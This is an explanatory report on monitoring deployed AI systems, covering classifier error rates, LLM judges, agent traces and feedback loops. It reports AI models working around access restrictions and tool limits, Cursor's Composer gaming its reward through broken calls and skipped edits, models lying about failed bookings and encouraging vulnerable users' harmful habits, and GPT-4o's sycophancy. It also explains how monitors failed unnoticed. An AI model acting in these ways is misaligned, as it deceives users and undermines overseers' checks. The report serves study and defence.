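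Lowering the threshold stops more attackers but also blocks more legitimate users, such as chemistry teachers. A provider can reduce both errors at once only by making the classifier better at telling the two groups apart. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes one attempt to do this. Staff revised the classifier's "constitution", a written account of forbidden and allowed content, and described benign uses in detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, wrote new training data from the revised text and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still reacted to harmful requests and to dual-use research, which can serve both medicine and weapons. The company reports that the new version blocks far fewer benign questions about biology.

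### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when the harm is rare. Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations a day and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. Its classifier has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of harmful conversations, and a specificity of 99.5%, meaning that it passes 99.5% of harmless ones. A day's results look like this:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
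|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 49,995 | 50,945 |
| Passed | 50 | 9,949,005 | 9,949,055 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

Of about 50,900 flags, 950 are correct. The classifier is still useful, since about 1.9% of flagged cases are harmful, compared with 0.01% of all cases. But if the provider banned every flagged account, it would ban more than 50 innocent people for each guilty one.

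If the classifier caught all 1,000 harmful conversations, the share of flags that were correct would rise only from 1.9% to 2.0%. If specificity rose to 99.95% instead, false alarms would fall to about 5,000 and that share would reach 16%.

The usual solution is to run a second, slower check on only the flagged cases. Suppose an LLM judge reviews the 50,945 flags with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. It keeps 855 harmful conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones, so nearly half of the remaining flags are correct and a team of reviewers could read them all. However, the two checks together miss 145 harmful conversations a day, compared with 50 for the classifier alone. The calculation also assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent of the classifier's. If both mistake crime novels for harmful content, the judge will keep many of the classifier's false alarms.

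Appeals from people who lose their accounts give the provider some evidence about its mistakes. Anthropic's hub reports about 398,000 appeals from banned users in the first half of 2026 and about 42,000 overturned bans, or roughly one overturned ban for every nine appeals. This ratio doesn't measure the share of bans that were mistaken, because some innocent people never appeal and a reviewer may turn down a good appeal.

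### LLM judges

An LLM judge grades a conversation according to a set of instructions. For example, a shop might also give the judge its returns policy and ask, "Did the agent refuse a refund that this policy allows?" The answer to a narrow question like this is easier to check against human judgment than a rating of the reply from one to ten.

How well the judge agrees with people is harder to measure than it seems. Suppose a supervisor reads 1,000 conversations and marks 20 as bad. The judge also marks 20, but only ten are the same ones. The two agree on 980 conversations, or 98%, although the judge missed half of the bad ones. A judge that called every conversation good would also score 98%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, removes the agreement that chance would produce:

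κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement for the first judge is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98, or 0.9608, so its kappa is about 0.49. The judge that approves everything has a kappa of zero, so the shop learns very little from a vendor who quotes only the 98%.

Anthropic uses language models as judges on a large scale, and its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) advises outside researchers on how to interpret Claude's answers to set questions about conversations. When a question calls for a judgment, Claude makes one even if the conversation gives no basis for it. If asked about users' attitudes to running, for example, it might decide that someone dislikes running because he asked for book recommendations. If asked to criticise a conversation in which the assistant behaved well, it will find a fault and state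 it plainly. A monitoring team that asks "What went wrong here?" about every conversation will therefore get reports of faults even in conversations that had none.

The instructions add to this by telling Claude to slightly prefer descriptions that make harmful behaviour clear, and the resulting summaries sometimes overstate safety problems. Anthropic withdrew all the answers to one question from a study by Oxford researchers because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had made them misleading. The appendix recommends a "nothing notable" option for every such question, or a separate classifier that first picks out the conversations worth asking about. This advice comes from experience and has no error rates, so an organisation still has to measure its own judge on its own conversations.

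The shop also has to keep measuring the judge's accuracy, because the judge is a model too and its provider may update it. If the share of refunds the judge marks as bad doubles in the week of an update, the refunds themselves may not have changed. The shop can guard against this by keeping a few hundred conversations graded by people and rerunning the judge on them before trusting a trend.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

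If the error rates are known, the true prevalence can be calculated from the share of flags. Flags come from two places: harmful conversations that the judge catches and harmless ones that it flags by mistake. So

observed rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity),

and solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

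In the example, the observed rate is 50,945 out of 10 million, or 0.50945%. The formula gives (0.0050945 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.0001, which is the true rate of 1 in 10,000.

If the true specificity is 99.4% but the team still believes it is 99.5%, the judge flags 60,944 conversations and the formula gives a prevalence of 0.116%, nearly 12 times too high. If the true specificity is 99.6%, the formula gives a negative prevalence, so the team can at least see that something is wrong.

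An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the judge's specificity is hard to avoid. If people check 10,000 harmless conversations and find that the judge flagged 50, the 95% margin on its specificity is about 0.14 points in either direction. They would have to check more than eight million to estimate a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 to within half its value. The formula works well for common failures. If 5% of the shop's conversations contained an error, misjudging specificity by the same tenth of a point would move the estimate only from 5% to 5.1%.

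When harm is rare, reading the flagged conversations is a better use of human reviewers' time. If reviewers read a random 2,000 of the 50,945 flags, they should find about 37 harmful conversations, which implies roughly 950 among all flags, give or take 300. This figure doesn't depend on an estimate of the classifier's specificity, but it leaves out the harm that the classifier missed. The 50 missed conversations are scattered among almost ten million others, so a random sample of unflagged conversations won't find them. Reviewers can read conversations that scored just below the threshold or plant test cases with known answers, but both methods find only the kinds of misses that someone expected.

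Reviewers also disagree with each other, particularly about borderline cases, so it helps to have two people grade the same conversations independently. Rao and colleagues list how to balance automated and human-validated monitoring as an open question in the field.

Published figures on harm rarely include enough information for this sort of correction. Anthropic's figure of 15,079 child-safety reports covers only what its detectors found. Nobody can estimate prevalence from it without knowing how many files and conversations the detectors examined and what share of abuse they missed. A higher figure next year could result from more abuse, more users or a better classifier.

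### Following an agent's steps

An agent can cause harm even when the text it writes is harmless. The refund agent may correctly tell a customer that £40 is on its way, but open someone else's order in the process. To detect this, the shop needs a trace, which records each step the agent took, including every tool call and its result. Naveed and colleagues point out that checking only the final reply can miss endless loops, half-finished tasks and right answers reached by unsafe means.

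Ordinary rules can check much of a trace. A program can block a refund that is larger than the order, is the second on the same order, or comes before the identity check. These rules need no judge and raise few false alarms, but they miss problems the shop didn't anticipate.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives examples that would be hard to write rules for in advance. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. A request to a link shortener is ordinary unless a restriction makes it a violation, so a monitor needs information about the agent's restrictions as well as its actions. Some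 cases involved US government agency websites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

Traces are also of little use until someone examines them. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts in September 2026 and identified four cybersecurity evaluations, all built by the same outside partner, in which its models had reached the open internet. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, writes that models had such unintended access 141,006 times, with three incidents of hacking real websites. The evidence was already in the logs, but Anthropic noticed it only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old records. In thezvi's view, this undermines the report's argument that monitoring would reveal a badly misbehaving model, and the objection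 seems fair.

Anthropic has since extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection. Monitoring is also harder for companies that assemble an agent from several services, because parts of the trace may be stored in different systems. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure among the difficulties practitioners report.

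### A quality failure in full: Claude in August and September 2025

Declining quality is harder to detect than a forbidden topic because a slightly worse answer contains nothing for a classifier to recognise. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes one such decline in unusual detail. Three faults in the software and hardware that serve Claude overlapped for several weeks and made its answers worse, although the model itself had not changed.

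The first began on 5 August 2025. Anthropic was preparing servers for a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could take in up to a million tokens (word fragments), and a routing error sent some ordinary requests to them. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread traffic across servers greatly increased the share, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests were misrouted. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted. Routing was also "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server was likely to return to it with the next message. Some people therefore had consistently poor service while others noticed no problem.

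The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context. A question in English might get an answer with a Thai greeting in the middle, and programmers saw obvious syntax errors in the code they got back. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

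The third fault was in the step where Claude picks each word from a list of likely candidates. In December 2024 engineers found that the most probable word sometimes vanished from the list, and they added a workaround. In late August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed another fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable words quickly. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on how many requests a server processed together and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. The problem affected Haiku 3.5 and possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

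Anthropic used benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks by engineers, and released changes to a small group first. But it admitted in its postmortem that the evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". One reason is that Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so it may still pass the test. Another reason is noise in the scores. Suppose a misrouted request succeeds 60% of the time instead of 90%. If 0.8% of requests are affected, the average falls by 0.24 percentage points, but chance typically moves the score on a 1,000-question benchmark by about one point. If 16% are affected, the average falls by nearly five points, which the benchmark would show only if its questions were routed in the same way as customers' requests. Anthropic has promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems, which suggests that it wasn't doing so before.

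The problem would also have been hard to detect with outside tests. With 0.8% of requests going to a wrong server, hourly test messages like those Chauvin and colleagues sent would have reached one about once every five days.

User reports revealed the faults that tests had missed, though slowly. Complaints began in early August and seemed no different from usual. By late August they were frequent and persistent enough for Anthropic to open an investigation. When they jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's change in traffic. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports were inconsistent. They became more useful once engineers knew what to look for. Engineers had removed the faulty code from Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, and complaints about Opus 3 that matched the same fault led them to remove it there on 12 September. They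 also removed it from Sonnet 4, although they never reproduced the fault there. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the status-page record, marks the incident as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first misrouted request.

Anthropic has since developed evaluations that distinguish working from broken versions more reliably, and it checks new releases for unexpected characters. It also asks users to keep reporting problems. Complaints also miss some problems, because people seldom object to faults they enjoy, such as the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of 2025.

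### When the monitor is switched off

Every calculation so far assumes that the classifier is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in which it was not. Anthropic pays contractors, through outside vendors, to talk to its models and rate the answers. It first released models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms the contractors used. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

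The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of anything a classifier would have flagged, so the failure left no trace where staff would have looked. With the specificity in the earlier example, 133 million harmless exchanges would produce some 665,000 false alarms, so the absence of any alarms over eleven months was strong evidence that the classifier wasn't working. A provider can check for this by comparing the number of exchanges served with the number classified for each route into its models. It can also send a known harmful test message down each route every day to see whether the block works.

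Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 examine every message the contractors had sent in those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, about one for every 111,000 exchanges. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible dual uses and no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

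That is reassuring about the 62, but it is weaker evidence about the 378 red-teaming transcripts, where a harmful question looks like part of the job. If 34 of the 378 had come from someone with bad intentions, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in 20. The report acknowledges that an attacker could probably have got hired by a vendor, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Staff also could not learn from the flagged transcripts how many harmful ones Sonnet 5 had failed to flag.

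The same platforms had a second failure. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. This access remained open for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, which is impressive, but it matters more that the access had been open for weeks before the tip.

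Anthropic's first risk report, in February 2026, did not treat the contractor platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low", and it thinks other gaps of this kind are more likely than it had believed. Naveed and colleagues found a similar weakness across the field, in that none of their 94 sources covered an entire production system. A complete list of the routes by which people and programs reach a model is useful because even an accurate classifier gives no protection on a route missing from the list.

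### Privacy and analysis in aggregate

Users have good reasons to object to staff reading everything, but protecting their privacy makes faults harder to detect. In the 2025 incident, Anthropic's privacy controls limited when engineers could look at conversations that users had not reported, so the engineers couldn't examine many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults.

Aggregate analysis is an attempt to learn about many conversations without anyone reading them. Anthropic published its system in 2024 under the name Clio and now calls it Anthropic Insights. It works in these steps:

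1. The system draws a random sample of conversations.
2. Claude answers the same questions about each, such as what task the user is working on.
3. The system counts the answers to multiple-choice questions and groups free-text answers into clusters by similarity.
4. Claude writes a short description of each cluster.
5. The system drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts.

Researchers see only the descriptions and counts, not the conversations. In a 2026 pilot, groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each received results from about 250,000 conversations. Before the release, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London the clusters it planned to publish, along with two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify anyone. The specialists identified no users, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because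 the description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording.

Readers can also work out a hidden small number by subtraction. If a table shows that 70 of 100 conversations had low frustration and 29 had medium, the hidden category must contain the one remaining conversation. Anthropic regards this as harmful only if it reveals something about an identifiable person or group.

The protection discards rare patterns, and severe harm is usually rare. A harm that occurs in 1 conversation in 10,000 would appear about 25 times in a sample of 250,000. If the minimum cluster size were 50, the cluster would disappear, and researchers might conclude that the harm never occurred. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially after the Imperial test, and the higher minimums will protect users better but hide more of these cases. Aggregate analysis is good at finding common patterns that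 nobody thought to look for, such as thousands of people relying on a model for medical advice in a new way. A provider needs a targeted classifier on all traffic, and people with permission to read what it flags, to detect a rare harm that the provider can already describe.

Outside researchers also depend on what the provider chooses to share. Anthropic removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study, which covered 3.0% to 4.3% of the conversations. From clusters that described misuse, it cut only details of how users had got around its safeguards. The pilot also left out all business accounts and all traffic from companies that build their own products on Claude. That traffic would include an online shop's refund agent, so the shop would have to find out for itself whether the agent misleads customers.

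## How feedback from users and outcomes can mislead a system

To find out whether its agent misleads customers, the shop would probably start with the feedback they already send, such as ratings, complaints and appeals. This feedback is easy to collect, but each kind leaves out some customers, often the ones the agent treated worst.

| Signal | What it records | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
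| Ratings and surveys | How people felt just after the conversation | The many who never answer, and anyone who discovers the error later |
| Complaints | Problems that someone noticed and wrote about | People who don't know the agent wronged them |
| Edits to the output | Mistakes that a user spotted and could fix | Users who accept a wrong draft unread |
| Abandoned sessions | That someone left | The reason, since a satisfied customer may leave just as abruptly as one who gave up |
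| Appeals | Decisions that people contest | People who expect to lose, and everyone who got a refund by mistake |
| Real outcomes | What happened in the end | What would have happened if the system had decided differently |

One participant at the NIST workshops said that users will probably ignore pop-up surveys, or that only unhappy users will answer them. Rao and colleagues report this as a practitioner's view and give no measurements. They also cite research suggesting that people may not report problems if reporting is too much work or if they don't know they can.

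A survey like this can still mislead when the response rate changes. Suppose 1,000 of the shop's 10,000 customers are unhappy. If 20% of the unhappy customers and 2% of the happy ones answer, the shop gets 200 bad ratings and 180 good ones. The shop then makes the pop-up harder to close, and 4% of happy customers answer, while the rate among unhappy customers stays at 20%. The share of bad ratings falls from 53% to 36%, although the agent is no better.

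### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ratings can also be too favourable, because people sometimes like answers that are bad for them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what happened.

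OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the use of memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

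The update then went through the usual checks. Offline evaluations, which run the model on stored test questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares the results with the old one, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and was researching emotional reliance, but nobody had asked the testers to look for sycophancy, and no test required for release measured it.

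OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and vague unease among experts. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI says its A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among other measures, and the update had just trained the model to earn good ratings. If flattery earns approval, it will raise both the training reward and the test result, so a good test result is poor evidence that the training reward was right.

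OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The change should help, but a long-term measure still misses people who stop using the product, because they also stop rating it.

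OpenAI also now treats problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgment and the A/B results look good. It promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight, announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release.

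OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes "may have played a part", and it published no experiment that separated their effects. The case therefore does not prove that training on ratings produces flattery, although it is often cited as proof.

### Experiments with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, did run such an experiment, though without real users. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, and let it talk to simulated users, played by language models, who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They retrained the model on those ratings, let it talk to users again, and repeated the cycle until satisfaction stopped rising. They used four settings:

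- In therapy conversations, users wanted support for a harmful habit. The model learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence.
- In a booking service, the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.
- In conversations where users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, the model learned to leave out the risks.
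- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with extreme views.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Every simulated user in these runs rewarded it, which is unrealistic, particularly for therapy, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their habits, while giving the others proper advice.

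Such behaviour is hard to find by sampling conversations or running standard tests. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user (0.98 to the power of 50). On public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the trained models often scored about the same as the original, and with 2% vulnerable users there was no difference.

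Two attempted fixes only partly worked. The first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up to 75% of the data, the therapy model remained harmful, but its benchmark scores improved, so a developer relying on them would have underestimated the problem. The second used GPT-4o-mini as an LLM judge to remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking service, it stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. The judge often missed this because the question looks harmless. In the therapy and political settings, the judge recognised most of the harm, yet the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations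 that got through.

These results show what training on approval can do, but not how often it does so in commercial products. The simulated users followed simple rules, the longest conversations had two turns, and the largest model had 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues argue that only a small minority of real users need to behave like the simulated ones for the same problem to arise, which seems plausible. They also point out that paid raters are harder to exploit individually, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will grade it.

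### Training on live users at Cursor

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has trained its programming model, Composer, on feedback from real users at scale. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process. Cursor releases a version, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model, runs a set of tests and releases the updated model. One cycle takes about five hours. In an A/B test, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

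Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Staff noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling steeply and changed the reward.

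Jackson and colleagues argue that live training has a built-in defence because real users want their work done, so each trick effectively becomes a bug report. This works when users can see the failure. The customers in the simulated booking service couldn't see it, and neither can a programmer who accepts code with a hidden security flaw. Cursor usually gets its feedback within an hour of an edit, but such a flaw may take months to surface.

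A system that chooses when to act can raise its success rate by skipping attempts that are likely to fail. Cursor reports that an earlier retraining of Tab, its code-completion model, led to 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Programmers benefited from fewer interruptions but got hardly any more useful code. A team that watched only the acceptance rate could reward a model for making no suggestion whenever a task was difficult.

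### When a good prediction looks like a mistake

If staff act on a prediction that a patient will deteriorate, they may change the outcome the hospital later uses to judge that prediction. Outcomes can therefore mislead, even though they seem safer than opinions because a patient either deteriorates or doesn't.

Suppose 100 patients would deteriorate without extra treatment. A model flags 80 of them, so its sensitivity is 80%. Staff treat everyone it flags, which prevents 60 of those 80 from deteriorating. The hospital's records then show only 40 patients who deteriorated: 20 whom the model missed and 20 who deteriorated despite treatment. The model flagged 20 of those 40, so its measured sensitivity falls to 50%, because the 60 patients helped by treatment no longer count as correct predictions. At a hospital where staff ignored every alert, the same model would still score 80%.

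Treatment also makes false alarms seem more common. If the model also flagged 120 patients who would have been fine, 80 of its 200 alerts (40%) were correct. After treatment, only 20 of the 200 flagged patients deteriorate, so only 10% of the alerts look correct in the records.

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) analyses this problem for a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. If doctors arrange follow-up for high-risk patients, the measured share of correct alerts will be too low and the measured share of correct all-clears too high. The prediction can also influence the label. A doctor in the emergency department may be more willing to readmit a patient the model has flagged as high-risk, and the readmission then counts as a correct prediction.

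In other cases, acting on a harmful prediction makes it come true. Suppose a model predicts that 100 patients will die soon, but 50 of them would survive with full treatment. If doctors offer all 100 only comfort care and 95 die, the model's predictions appear to be 95% correct instead of 50%. *Why relying on AI outcome models may not be a good idea*, in the trade publication pharmaphorum, reports a warning that even highly accurate models can cause such "harmful self-fulfilling prophecies". Hospitals usually check these models by monitoring their accuracy, which in this example would have improved.

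### What retraining does

A hospital that sees sensitivity fall to 50% may retrain the model on recent records. Suppose the 200 flagged patients all had the same warning sign. Without treatment, 40% of such patients deteriorate, but early treatment has lowered the rate in the records to 10%. The retrained model therefore estimates their risk at 10%. If the hospital sends alerts only above 20%, the alerts stop and nobody gets early treatment. The next year, 80 of 200 such patients deteriorate, the following retraining restores the 40% estimate, and the alerts return. The deterioration rate would keep alternating between 10% and 40%.

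Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of this process. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcomes it is meant to predict. Let θ stand for the model's settings and D(θ) for the data that result when people use that model. Retraining then chooses

θ(next) = the θ with the lowest average error on D(θ(now)).

A model is performatively stable if this retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a single stable model when ε < γ/β, where ε is an upper bound on how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the error function, and β is an upper bound on how fast its slope can change. Each round then multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If the data respond too strongly, retraining may never converge, as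 in the hospital example.

A stable model may still do harm, as one of their examples shows (adapted here from coin flips to loans, with numbers added). A bank lends to two equally large groups, of whom 70% and 30% would pay late at the standard interest rate. It charges more interest when the model forecasts a late-payment rate above 50% and less when the forecast is below that. Each percentage point of difference between the forecast and 50% moves the real late-payment rate 0.2 points in the same direction from its level at standard interest. A forecast of 70% for the riskier group therefore raises its real rate to 74%. The bank retrains the model, which now forecasts 74%, and the real rate rises to 74.8%. With further retraining, the forecast and the real rate converge on 75% for this group and 25% for the other.

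At that point the forecasts match the results exactly, retraining changes nothing, and a monitor would find no fault with the model. But five percentage points of the riskier group's late-payment rate exist only because the bank acted on the forecast. Minimizing the error would make this worse. The model with the smallest average squared error forecasts 83.3% and 16.7%, and the real rates become 76.7% and 23.3%. Its forecasts are too extreme, but they push outcomes closer to 0% or 100%, where they are easier to predict, and this reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), a predictor can be well calibrated on the outcomes it shapes and still have the highest possible average error on them.

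Retraining can also go wrong when a system has no effect on outcomes but decides which ones people observe. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police force that sends an officer each day to one of two districts, with probabilities based on past recorded crime. The officer can record crime only in the district he visits. If the true daily chances of finding crime are 10% in one district and 11% in the other, the force eventually sends him to the 11% district every time. If the chances are equal, the long-run split of visits depends on luck and on the force's initial records.

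They also ran a simulation with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. To match the true rates, the police should have sent 61% of patrols to the district with the most past records and 39% to a randomly chosen one. When the system trained only on crimes that officers discovered, it sent every patrol to the district with the most records. Adding residents' reports reduced the error but did not remove it.

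Ensign and colleagues' solution is to discard a larger share of the records from places that officers visit more often. Suppose officers make 90 visits to one district and 10 to another, and find crime on 20% of visits to each. That gives 18 records and 2. If the force keeps 10% of the first set and 90% of the second, it keeps 1.8 records from each on average, which correctly shows equal crime, but it discards more than 80% of its data. The method assumes that officers and residents record crime in proportion to its true rate, and Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction may fail where this is untrue.

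Retraining can make a medical model less accurate. In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this in intensive care, using records of 130,000 admissions in New York and Boston and varying how often doctors followed the model and how well treatment worked. With sensitivity held at 90%, a single retraining cut the specificity of a model that predicted death by 9% to 39%, so it raised more false alarms while catching the same share of deaths. One model can also spoil the data for another. The death model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when it was built after a kidney-injury model was already in use. When both ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. No method of updating worked in every case. The ranges are wide because they depend on how doctors respond, which a hospital seldom knows in advance.

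### Remedies and their costs

EU law requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to address these feedback loops. All the remedies involve either collecting some information that the system didn't influence or recording how it influenced the rest.

The easiest step is to log interventions. Vaid and colleagues conclude that hospitals may have to record when staff use a model for prediction to remain possible. A useful log records whether the alert appeared, who saw it, what they did and when. Suppose staff acted on 180 of the 200 alerts, and 8 of the 20 untreated patients deteriorated, or 40%, which is the true risk without treatment. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) develops a related approach that measures performance among patients with similar characteristics, so that the result doesn't depend on how often doctors treat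 them.

Such comparisons work only if the records contain everything that influenced the doctors' choice. If doctors left the 20 patients untreated because they looked well, that group was healthier from the start, and the model will seem to overestimate risk. The sample is also so small that, with 8 cases out of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. If staff act on every alert, there are no untreated patients to compare.

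A hospital can avoid the problem of doctors' choices with a held-out group. It calculates scores for a random set of patients, hides the scores from staff, and later checks them against the outcomes. This would be hard to defend in the sepsis example, because measuring a sensitivity of 80% to within about eight points would require around 100 patients with hidden scores who go on to deteriorate, and alerts would have saved about 60 of them. The method is easier to justify before anyone knows whether the alerts help, or when the intervention is mild. Feng and colleagues, for instance, consider randomly assigning patients to a follow-up appointment or an ordinary discharge.

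A bank can do something similar by lending to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. If it makes 500 such loans and 20% default, at a loss of £3,000 each, learning whether its refusals are right costs it £300,000.

Before paying for a permanent held-out group, an organisation can test whether its predictions change outcomes at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random while collecting the first data, before anyone trains a model. If outcomes differ between people who received a "yes" and people who received a "no", the prediction itself had an effect. For outcome rates a and b, they estimate the number of people needed in each group as

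N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²].

This gives about 175 people per group to detect a difference between 40% and 30%, and about 18,400 to detect one between 40% and 39%. These are minimums. With 175 people per group, the test would miss the ten-point difference about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many people. The method also requires giving people predictions unrelated to their needs, which a shop might do with product suggestions but a hospital could not do with sepsis predictions. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that the test is too expensive or unethical in some settings. The simple version of their test assumes that a prediction affects everyone in the same way.

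For a language model, randomised review is usually more practical. The shop can have staff read a random sample of conversations, whether or not the customer complained, and read a higher proportion of those likely to contain unnoticed harm. It might review 10% of refusals and 1% of approved refunds, then count each reviewed refusal ten times and each reviewed approval a hundred times when estimating the overall error rate. This takes staff time, and reviewers will still miss harm that appears only after the conversation ends. Phoning some customers who abandoned a session would reveal some of that harm.

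Finally, developers should evaluate a system with data they didn't use to train it. If the shop trains its agent on customer ratings, it should judge the agent by something else, such as whether an independent reviewer agrees with each refund decision. The shop needs a different kind of signal as well as new cases, because customers would reward the same flattery in new thumbs-up ratings. It therefore has to pay for labels that it can't use for training. It also has to accept a bad result from a few hundred reviewed cases when thousands of customer ratings look good. OpenAI faced this choice in April 2025.

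## From alert to correction

Suppose the shop's monitor flags a single conversation one morning. A customer wanted to return a kettle she had bought 20 days earlier. The agent refused, citing a 14-day limit, although the shop's policy allows 30 days. Nobody yet knows that an overnight job rebuilt the agent's document search and brought back last year's policy.

Naveed and colleagues divide monitoring into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. Software does most of the detecting and notifying, but people do most of the setup and diagnosis, and often most of the repair.

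### One alert, six stages

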